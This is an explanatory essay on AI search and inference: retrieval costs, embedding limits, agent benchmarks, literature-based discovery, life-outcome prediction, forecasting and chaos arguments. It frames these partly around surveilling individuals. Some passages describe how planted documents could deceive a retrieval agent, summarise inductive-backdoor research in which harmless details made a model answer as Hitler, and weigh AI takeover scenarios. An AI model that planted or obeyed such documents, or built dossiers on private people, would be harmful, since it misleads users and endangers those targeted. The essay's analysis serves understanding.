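The AI agents that identified people from their posts first had to find the right pages among billions on the web. An LLM can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Even a model that takes a million tokens can read only about a thousand documents of 1,000 tokens each. To use a larger collection, it needs retrieval, which means selecting the documents relevant to a question.

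### From a question to a page

Most retrieval systems prepare the collection in advance. Software splits each document into passages, and a small model turns each passage into an embedding. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into an embedding, and the system finds the passages with the closest embeddings (a nearest-neighbour search). A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, then puts the best candidates in order. The LLM reads the top few and answers.

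If one stage drops the answer, later stages can't recover it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed their agents only the first 512 tokens of each document to save money, although the documents averaged more than 5,000 words. For 13.5% of the questions, this cut the answer out of every document that contained it.

An agent can make up for some of these losses by reading the first results, thinking of a better query and searching again, often more than 20 times. But a search can return more text than the model can take in. In an example from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a single search returned about 3.19 million characters to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the run ended without an answer. A later version of the same agent cut long results short and kept notes in a file, and it answered correctly.

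### What it would cost to read everything

A billion documents of 1,000 tokens each contain a trillion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of them for $100,000.

Recent prices are somewhat higher. A June blog post, *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 per million input tokens, which brings the total to $250,000. If the model also wrote a 20-token verdict on each document, at $1.50 per million output tokens, that would add $30,000. The much stronger model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement costs $10 per million input tokens, so the reading alone would cost $10 million.

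So a government or a large company could afford to have a model read a billion documents once. But each new question may need another reading, and a thousand such questions would cost $250 million even with the cheap model. During the first reading, the model could also record 200 tokens of facts about each document, which would add about $300,000 to the cost. Later searches could use these notes instead of the originals, but would miss anything that nobody had thought to ask the model to record.

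Machine records are a harder case. The internet traffic database that several branches of the US military reportedly bought adds over 100 billion records a day. If each record took 100 tokens, reading them all with the cheap model would cost $2.5 million a day, or more than $900 million a year. An agency would presumably filter such records with ordinary software first.

Searching is much cheaper than reading everything if there are only a few questions. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports a run in which agents built on GPT-5 used 27.5 billion input tokens on 1,266 hard questions, or about 22 million per question. Most of that was rereading, because every step sends the model its earlier work again. At $0.25 per million tokens, a question would cost about $5.40, or less if the provider discounted repeated text. The trillion tokens would be enough for about 46,000 such searches. But one search of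 this length for each of 300 million people would cost about $1.6 billion, so compiling a file on everybody would still be expensive if each person required a long investigation.

### What a single embedding cannot represent

Embeddings have a limit that better training can't remove. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) considers a collection of n documents. The question and each document have one embedding each, made of d numbers and scaled to length 1. The system scores each document by the dot product of its embedding and the question's, which is higher the more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.

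Suppose that any group of k documents could be the right answer to some question, and that every right document must outscore every wrong one by at least 2γ, to leave some room for noise. Weller and colleagues proved that this is possible only if

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k documents.

The proof counts how many questions fit into the space. For any two different groups, some document belongs to the first but not the second, and another to the second but not the first. The first document must score 2γ higher than the other on the first group's question and 2γ lower on the second group's question. The two questions' embeddings must therefore be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the questions don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there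 are at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d questions, which is the right-hand side above.

The table gives the smallest d that the formula allows when γ is 0.1, which is roughly typical of real models.

| Documents | 2 relevant | 100 relevant | 1,000 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 713 | 6,177 |
| 100 billion | 21 | 905 | 8,098 |

Systems that search the whole web mostly use fewer than 1,000 numbers per embedding, and the largest research models use about 4,096. At these sizes, the formula rules out some questions with a thousand relevant documents, but none with only a couple. It doesn't identify which groups of documents can't be retrieved, and nobody will ever ask for most of them. The limit also depends on the margin. With unlimited precision and no margin, about 2k numbers would be enough to retrieve any k documents from a collection of any size, but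 real systems round their numbers.

The researchers also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a made-up person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, paired in nearly every possible way. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

| Method | 50,000 documents: recall in top 100 | 46 documents: recall in top 2 |
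|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (one embedding per document) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini (one embedding per document) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever (one embedding per document) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many embeddings per document) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

These scores are very low for such easy questions, but the theorem doesn't explain most of the failure. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the 46 documents directly, without a language model, 12 numbers per document were enough to get every question right, while the models' embeddings had up to 4,096. Something in how the models learn must stop them from using that capacity. Training one on similar questions barely helped.

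Keyword search avoids the problem because it in effect gives each word its own dimension, which provides far more dimensions. But it fails when the query and document use different words. When the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3. Having an LLM read the candidate documents also avoids the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly. This doesn't scale to a billion documents, but it suits a shortlist if the first search has put the right documents on it.

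An agent can combine these methods and try one synonym after another in a keyword search. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that BM25 can be enough for an agent if it is properly set up and returns enough results. The limit therefore matters most for simple systems that run one embedding search and use the results without checking them.

### Finding one fact

BrowseComp, the best-known test of search agents, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find on the web. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, score about 84% on Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. Small differences between the top models mean little because scores vary by source. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, which would put it ahead of Astra, and when OpenRouter ran the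 test itself in August, its best result was 89.0%, from Opus 5.

BrowseComp-Plus uses 830 of the same questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so researchers can change the search engine while keeping everything else constant. These were some of the scores at its launch in August 2025.

| Model | Accuracy with keyword search | Accuracy with embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
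| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Embeddings performed much better here, which seems to contradict both LIMIT and the Pi-Serini result. But BrowseComp questions describe things indirectly, so their words often don't appear in the answer. The agents also received only the top five results of each search, which makes the order of results matter a great deal.

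The stronger models also searched more. With embeddings, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and GPT-4.1 about nine. How a model reacts to a failed search matters too. According to *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, GPT-5.5 tended to drop a guess it couldn't confirm and go back to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to keep searching for the same wrong candidate.

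AI models have improved even faster at finding a passage within one very long text. In one OpenAI test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

### How much of this is searching?

High BrowseComp scores partly reflect what the models already know. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and other models answered 20% to 26%. With search, more than half of the agents' queries started from the model's own guesses rather than something it had found.

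The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets.

The lower scores are probably the better guide to how well a system would investigate private individuals. A model's training data usually includes a lot about the actors, scientists and football clubs in a typical quiz question, but nothing about a particular nurse in Leeds. Models newer than those in this study would presumably do better on the new questions, but they would still lack facts that appeared after their training.

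### Finding everything

Someone looking for one fact can stop once they find it, but counting how many people attended a meeting, or showing that a person never attended one, requires finding every relevant document.

GPT-5's searches on BrowseComp-Plus found 79% of the documents that human checkers had marked as evidence. The questions have about six such documents each. If GPT-5 had needed all six, and had found each independently 79% of the time, it would have had the full set for 24% of the questions. It answered 70% correctly, because an agent can often reach the right answer with part of the evidence.

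Proof of absence is harder. Suppose that there is an even chance that a file contains a record of a certain payment, and that a search finds such records 79% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the record exists falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

This is useful evidence but far from proof. With 99% recall, the figure would be about 1%. Users can rarely calculate this figure, because recall on a new collection is unknown unless somebody has read a sample of it in full.

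*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested counting in long documents, each made by joining many short texts such as text messages or app reviews. Models had to answer questions such as which category was most common, or how a user's messages changed after a certain date. A model could easily classify any one text, but to answer it had to classify nearly all of them and add up the results. A count off by one earned 75% of the credit, and each further unit of error removed a quarter of the remaining credit.

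| Model, reading about 128,000 tokens directly | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% |
| o3 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% |

The last score comes from *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used only 50 questions, so the score could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Still, models have clearly improved since the three oldest in the table, which were the leading models when the test came out. GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor mainly because it often declined to answer, which may be better for an investigator than a wrong count. On texts of 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right.

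Models seem to have difficulty adding up their classifications. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each text, scores rose by only 1 to 11 points. This suggests an easy fix, letting the model write its classifications to a file and count them with a program. With mini-swe-agent, software that lets a model work on files through typed commands, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 64% to 86%, and the cost per question fell from $0.69 to $0.22. Similarly, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) raised GPT-5's score over a range of text lengths from 59% to 81% by letting it delegate parts of the work to copies of itself. Each comparison used the same model throughout, so better tools raised scores about as much as a new generation of models would.

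These fixes work best on texts that come in neat, separate pieces. The other half of the Oolong test uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons and includes questions such as how many times they rolled the dice. The players interrupt each other and return to earlier events. GPT-5 averaged 47% and Gemini 3 Pro 58%. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it had a simple search tool instead of the whole transcript, because the answer was spread over dozens of places.

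Pham and colleagues set a task closer to surveillance. The model gets about 120,000 tokens of documents on 160 invented people and must name everyone who meets three to five conditions, such as working nights and eating fruit. Five people qualify, and many others miss by a single condition. For instance, a person with a watermelon-scented candle doesn't count as a fruit eater. GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right five in 58% of cases when it read the documents directly. It did so in only 42% with mini-swe-agent, although that software had helped a lot with counting. The best result was 66%, from the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with the same software.

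This scoring is strict because one wrong name makes the whole answer wrong. If the model judged each of the 160 people independently, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time to get the whole list right 58% of the time. That accuracy is very good for a shortlist, but across a million people the same error rate would produce about 3,400 mistakes, so the base-rate problem returns even if the model reads very well.

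### When the answer is missing

*LiveBrowseComp* also describes a test in which searches couldn't succeed. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleadingly similar ones. Models searching this collection got an average of 6.2% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory without a search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without search to 8.0% with it.

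Searching therefore led the models to abandon correct answers they already had. But an agent that reports finding nothing, which would often be the right response, scores no better than one that names the wrong person, so these figures don't show how often the agents made something up.

After a search returned a supporting document, the four models the researchers examined used it within the next three steps only 25% to 32% of the time. Some of the unused documents may have repeated what the agent had already found, but the result fits the finding that the agents mostly followed their own guesses. It also means that a document can reach the model without affecting its answer.

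### When documents disagree

Conflicts are hard to notice when no single document looks wrong. Pham and colleagues gave models 700 short memos containing 2,500 statements and asked them to find exactly the 15 memos that contradicted the rest. In their example, one memo names the teacher of an algebra course, another assigns that teacher to Monday morning, and a third assigns the algebra teacher to Friday afternoon.

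| GPT-5.6 Sol's method | All 15 found, with no errors | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the statements into a table and checking it with a program | 100% | $0.58 |
| Splitting the memos among many calls to the model | 92% | $7.23 |
| Reading everything directly | 44% | $1.17 |
| Searching by embeddings | 6% | $2.77 |

Embedding search did worst because it finds memos on the same subject, but the contradiction appears only when someone combines two of them and compares the result with a third. A system that builds one table of facts can check every claim against every other. Weaker models scored lower with the same software, though some gained more from it. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 0% when reading directly to 64% with the software, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 0%.

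In the test that produced the perfect score, the memo that disagrees with the others is always the wrong one. In real records, the one that disagrees may be the only one that is up to date, as when a single data broker has a person's new address. The score therefore shows that a model can spot a disagreement, but not that it can decide which record is correct.

Planted documents exploit the same gap. A planted document has to appear in the search results and then convince the model. The first is easier for someone who can guess the question, because search engines rank documents by how closely they match it. The misleading documents in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment were ordinary web pages, not written to deceive an AI, yet once the real evidence was gone, the models got wrong most of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Deliberate fakes could mislead models more often,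 though the experiment can't show how much more.

A consistency check would catch a single fake that contradicts many real records. But if someone planted five documents that agreed with one another and only one real record existed, the same check would flag the real one. People with few records are therefore the easiest to lie about, and a model is also least likely to have other information about them that would cast doubt on the fakes.

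## Inferring new facts and predicting events

The searches described so far are for information that at least one document states. An AI with wide access to data might also work out facts that nobody has written down, or predict events. Researchers have shown both to some degree. For some questions, though, the data doesn't contain enough information to answer them, and a more intelligent system would do no better.

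### Joining two medical literatures

In 1986, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago's library school suggested that fish oil might help treat Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. He got the idea by comparing medical articles about the disease with medical articles about fish oil. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains that patients with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood and platelets that clump together easily, and that fish oil contains an acid that reduces both. Nobody had connected these findings before.

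Researchers now call this approach literature-based discovery. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) describes its basic pattern as the ABC model. If some papers link A (fish oil) to B (blood thickness) and others link B to C (Raynaud's), but none links A to C, a link between A and C may be worth testing.

A double-blind trial soon followed, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. With fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from about 31 minutes to 46.5. Among patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused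 by another disease didn't benefit. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson cited an early report of this trial as support for his method.

The support is fairly weak. If the two oils worked equally well, fish oil would still lead by at least as much as five of 11 against one of nine about 12% of the time by chance. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) later combined the available trials, including three of fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement, although most of the trials were poor. Even so, Kastrin and colleagues write that clinical research confirmed the hypothesis. It seems fairer to say that Swanson found a good idea by reading, but the experiments never showed whether it was true.

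For years, researchers mostly tested new versions of the method by checking whether they found Swanson's early results again, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. That test is easy for people who already know the answer, and it doesn't count false leads. Tests of LLM versions can also be small. In *SKiM-GPT*, an LLM reads the abstracts behind each A–B–C link and scores the hypothesis, but the benchmark has only 14 hypotheses.

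### Testing predictions against later papers

A better test is to withhold recent papers from a method and check whether it can predict their findings. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (Chang, Ondov and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 3 million conclusions from biomedical papers published up to March 2023. Its system, ForeSCITE, turns each conclusion into an embedding and sorts the conclusions into 407 subjects. Within each subject, it estimates the direction in which the embeddings have moved over the years. It then moves a known conclusion's embedding further in that direction, and a language model turns the new position into a one-sentence hypothesis.

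The researchers listed the pairs of biomedical terms in these hypotheses, such as a treatment and a disease. They then counted the pairs that first appeared together after the cutoff.

| Source of the pairs | Share that were new and appeared later |
|---|---|
| Random terms | 0.00095% |
| Random terms, favouring well-connected ones | 0.689% |
| ForeSCITE at its best settings | about 2% |

ForeSCITE did about 2,000 times better than random guessing, but most of that advantage comes from knowing which terms scientists write about most. It did only about three times better than the second row. This understates its skill somewhat, because all the random pairs were new and some of ForeSCITE's weren't. But a pair counts as a success whenever a later paper's conclusion mentions both terms, even if the paper found that the treatment failed. Chang and colleagues also point out that the hypotheses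 that didn't count as successes weren't necessarily false, because scientists test few ideas in any period of a few years.

In a separate test, ForeSCITE produced 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, which engineers immune cells to attack cancer. GPT-5 picked the 240 that looked most novel, and two immunologists judged 37 of those new and plausible. In June 2026, another team reported that one of the 37, a treatment for a rare cancer called synovial sarcoma, controlled tumours in mice. Another of the paper's five showcase examples, a proposal to suppress a gene called TCF3, looks doubtful because a 2024 study that the paper cites found that TCF3 helps preserve the longer-lasting T cells that such a therapy needs.

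### AI systems that propose and check hypotheses

LLMs seem to be good at finding earlier research that can be combined into a new idea. *ResearchBench* (2026) tested LLMs on papers from 12 disciplines and found that they excelled at retrieving the work that had inspired each paper's hypothesis.

The clearest example of an AI joining scattered information comes from Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's system of AI agents. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. According to Imperial's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they chose a question they had already answered in the laboratory because checking answers to a new one could have taken years. The system proposed the right mechanism. José Penadés, who led the experiments, later said that all the necessary information had already been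 published in different places. The system had also read a 2023 paper by his team on the same pieces of DNA.

Data aggregation worked here as its supporters describe, but the researchers could recognise the right answer only because of their experiments. Co-Scientist's newer proposals are at an earlier stage. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the drugs Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia showed promise in cell lines but still need preclinical and clinical testing.

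Independent checks give mixed results. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that reads about 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code in a session of up to 12 hours. Of the seven discoveries the paper highlights, three matched findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system had not accessed during the session, and four were new. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of the system's hypotheses about radiation biology against simulations of what chance would produce. One held up well, one was uncertain and one was false.

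LLMs may also report connections too often. Evans (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 LLMs the background to scientists' recent papers and asked for hypotheses. Every model was far less likely than the scientists to propose that an expected effect would be absent. LLMs judging the novelty of the hypotheses strongly favoured those written by LLMs, so a second model may not filter the first one's ideas well. If this tendency carries over to investigations of people, an AI looking for a link between two suspects would report one too often.

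### Facts scattered through training data

The systems above could look up documents while they worked. A model can also learn a hidden fact during training, from examples that each reveal very little. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, which appeared only as a code number. A model trained this way could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it. Other models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased. The models did all this without writing out any reasoning, but results were unreliable for complicated patterns, especially with GPT-3.5, the smaller model.

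Three distances are normally enough to fix a point on a map, so the data already implied the answer. The experiment shows that a model can work out such an answer without being asked. This makes it harder to keep a private or dangerous fact out of a model, because even after someone deletes the explicit statements, the model may rebuild the fact from the remaining hints.

A newer experiment used training data closer to the "individually innocuous data" in Amodei's warning. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model began to answer as Hitler.

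Models have more trouble chaining two facts learned separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of one person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. When asked where the first person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance unless they could write out the steps. Leading models now usually reason in writing before they answer, which removes much of this difficulty, but only if they look for the intermediate fact.

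### What no analysis can recover

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, sets a limit on all such inference. Let X be a fact, Y a record that depends on it, and Z anything that someone works out from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average amount that one thing reveals about another. In plain words, analysing a record can't add information about the fact behind it.

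For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes down only the number of heads. There are four equally likely outcomes, so identifying the outcome takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers. The record gives two bits if it says 0 or 2, because each of those can happen in only one way. It gives one bit if it says 1, which happens half the time. On average, it therefore gives

¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits

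When the record shows 1, the first coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Anyone who understands the game can do as well as the best possible guesser, who names the full outcome correctly 75% of the time overall.

An AI can still infer a lot in practice without violating the theorem. Humans often extract much less from a record than it contains, as Claude Fable 5.2 showed by identifying who wrote unsigned reviews. The limit also applies only to that record and whatever is derived from it, so a photograph of the coins would supply the missing information. Some valuable facts also require very little information. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits (log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9), or 33 independent yes-or-no facts that each halve the number of people remaining, which helps explain why deanonymization works so well.

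### Why more data may not reveal the cause

Causes are harder to recover than identities. For example, an analyst might measure how much people read a certain website (X) and how often they attend protests (Y), scale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and find a correlation of 0.6. At least three explanations would fit that correlation.

| Explanation | Model | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 |
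|---|---|---|
| Reading leads to protesting | Y = 0.6X + noise | rises by 0.6 |
| Protesting leads to reading | X = 0.6Y + noise | none |
| Anger (U) leads to both | X = √0.6 U + noise; Y = √0.6 U + noise | none |

If anger and the noise follow normal distributions, all three models produce exactly the same pattern of X and Y, so a billion more observations of the same kind would not show which is right. But a government that blocked the website would reduce protests only if the first explanation were true.

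An experiment can test whether X causes Y by changing X and observing Y. Sometimes ordinary records contain something almost as good, such as a day when a website broke down for reasons unrelated to Y. An AI with access to many datasets would probably find more of these accidental experiments than human analysts do. The order of events can also help show whether X causes Y.

Not knowing the cause matters less to someone who only wants a list of names. A police force could use the correlation to guess who will attend a protest without knowing why, but it would need to know the cause to work out what would stop them.

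Mathematics is different because the axioms already determine what follows, and the difficulty is finding the proof. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither proof required a new observation. These results are strong evidence that AI can draw difficult conclusions from information it already has. They are much weaker evidence about how fast it could learn whether a leukaemia drug works, because patients' bodies take time to respond.

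### Physics from three frames of video

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* makes one of the boldest claims about how little data a superintelligence would need. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and many people of Einstein's ability. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Humanity receives a picture of about 4.2 million bits, then waits ten years for the next. By the third picture, physicists have worked out most of the physics of the senders' world.

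Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps only as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" that ranked below Newton's theory. He accepts that data limits what can be inferred, since one new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he argues that this limit is far above anything humans have achieved.

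In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that many laws would explain why an apple falls. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to assume an enormous mass outside the camera's view.

Newton's law predicts that two apples falling side by side will pull on each other, but they don't visibly move together, so they would even look like evidence against the law. If two 100-gram apples were half a metre apart, the pull would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, less than the slightest draught would. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) Henry Cavendish could measure such a force only with specialised equipment, including a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

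Newton's and Einstein's theories are harder still to tell apart. Their predictions differ by around one part in a billion near the Earth's surface, far too little for a webcam to detect. A video frame may contain millions of bits, but almost all of them describe things like the apple's colour and shape. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Part of the disagreement is about what the claim means. Yudkowsky wrote about inventing a hypothesis, while titotal mainly disputes that the AI would have good reason to believe the hypothesis. Yudkowsky may well be right about invention. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved space before Einstein needed it, and titotal's accelerating spaceship is close to a thought experiment that Einstein used. But an AI with a thousand explanations that fit equally well can't rely on any one of them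 to design a machine or a weapon.

titotal also points out that a clever inference can start from false data. The essay shows the reader an apple and some grass to reason from, then reveals that both pictures are computer-generated, and that the software behind them contained neither theory of gravity.

Real AI systems have far more to work with than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. Their training data includes physics textbooks, which summarise centuries of experiments. The story is therefore a poor model of the task they would face in physics, but the objection still applies wherever nobody has made the relevant measurement.

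### Predicting individual lives

Predicting what will happen to a person raises the same question of whether the data contains the answer. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They used the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. The researchers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with up to 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict them for the rest.

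The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every family the same guess. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills. For the other four outcomes, they scored only about 0.05.

An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, because √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89. An R² of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5%. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries, so thousands of extra variables and complex methods added very little.

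Lives may be more predictable than this result suggests. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from, and no data on what happened between ages 9 and 15. When Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families, they found important events and circumstances that the surveys had missed. Some of that information may exist in other records, and an AI with wider access could use it.

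*Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) drew on much richer records, with dated information from Danish government registers about the health, jobs, income and addresses of about 6 million people. Its model, life2vec, treats a life like a text, with events in place of words. The model used records up to the end of 2015 to predict who would die in the next four years. In a test group of adults, half of whom had died, it was right about 78% of the time. On the paper's main measure, it scored about 11% higher than the best alternative.

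In an ordinary population, far fewer than half of adults die within four years. Suppose the share is 1%, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. The formula for precision gives

(0.01 × 0.78) / (0.01 × 0.78 + 0.99 × 0.22) ≈ 3.5%

so more than 96% of the people it flagged would survive. An insurer could still make money from these predictions, because it only needs to know which groups have a higher risk. Someone planning around the death of one particular person would learn very little.

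LLMs could add information that neither study used, such as doctors' notes and private messages. This information should help most when someone is already making a decision, for example if they have written to a friend about leaving a job. It would help much less in predicting a car accident.

### Forecasting world events

Questions about elections, wars and economies are often more tractable than questions about a child's life six years ahead, because forecasters can use all the news up to the day they answer. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI models for probabilities and scores them once the outcomes are known. It uses the Brier score, which is the average of

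(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the institute reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its data (lower is better). The gap was already small, roughly the difference between someone who is always 91% sure and right 91% of the time, who would score about 0.08, and someone who is always 89% sure and right 89% of the time, who would score about 0.10.

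The institute projected from its trend line that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. This is not a measured result for the latest models, but models have improved greatly at search and reasoning since then, so rough parity on this kind of question by late 2026 is plausible.

Even if AI only matched superforecasters, it would have a large practical advantage, because a government can run a model on thousands of questions a day but can't hire thousands of superforecasters. The forecasting test supplies the questions, however, and intelligence agencies have sometimes been surprised by events that nobody had asked about. Matching the best humans also wouldn't show that much better forecasts are possible.

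### Pinball and the argument from chaos

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, used pinball to argue that some things can't be predicted well, however intelligent the forecaster is. In his simplified game, a ball bounces without friction between three discs. Each disc has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is at least 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a tiny distance d. The ball may then hit a slightly different point on the disc, where the curved surface faces a different way. The angle of the surface changes by at least d/R, and reflection doubles this to 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the uncertainty has grown to at least

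L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

so it grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m

or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents a way round this, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

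The range of useful prediction grows only slowly as instruments improve. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows useful prediction for about three bounces, and one a thousand times more accurate extends this to between seven and eight.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that, beyond about ten days, detailed simulations predict the weather less accurately than historical averages do. Even in chaotic systems, though, averages and other statistics often remain predictable when individual events aren't, and they accept that AI could far outperform humans at many tasks.

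AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to people. Small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, and their exact activity can become unpredictable in less than a second. Even a perfect copy of a brain might therefore soon diverge from the original. If so, an AI could not find the sentence that would make someone obey by simulating that person in full detail, though people can influence one another without simulating them. The argument is strongest against stories in which an AI takes over the world by making one odd remark whose long chain of consequences it has foreseen.

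Chaos is much weaker as a general defence against AI. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger thinks this is unlikely because humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and he expects intelligence to give some advantage even in chaotic systems.

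Critics also argue that chaos alone can't prevent successful planning, since humans build companies and win wars despite it. They add that an AI competing with humans would only have to predict better than humans do, and that nobody has shown that humans have already found most of what is predictable.

The way professionals play pinball supports the critics. Heninger acknowledges that they do well by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is reliable. They avoid the part of the board that he proved unpredictable.

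Catching the ball also removes the error that has built up, so a player who keeps intervening needs much less foresight. If a player can tolerate an error of 1 cm and errors grow fivefold per bounce, the precision required depends on how often the player can correct the ball's path.

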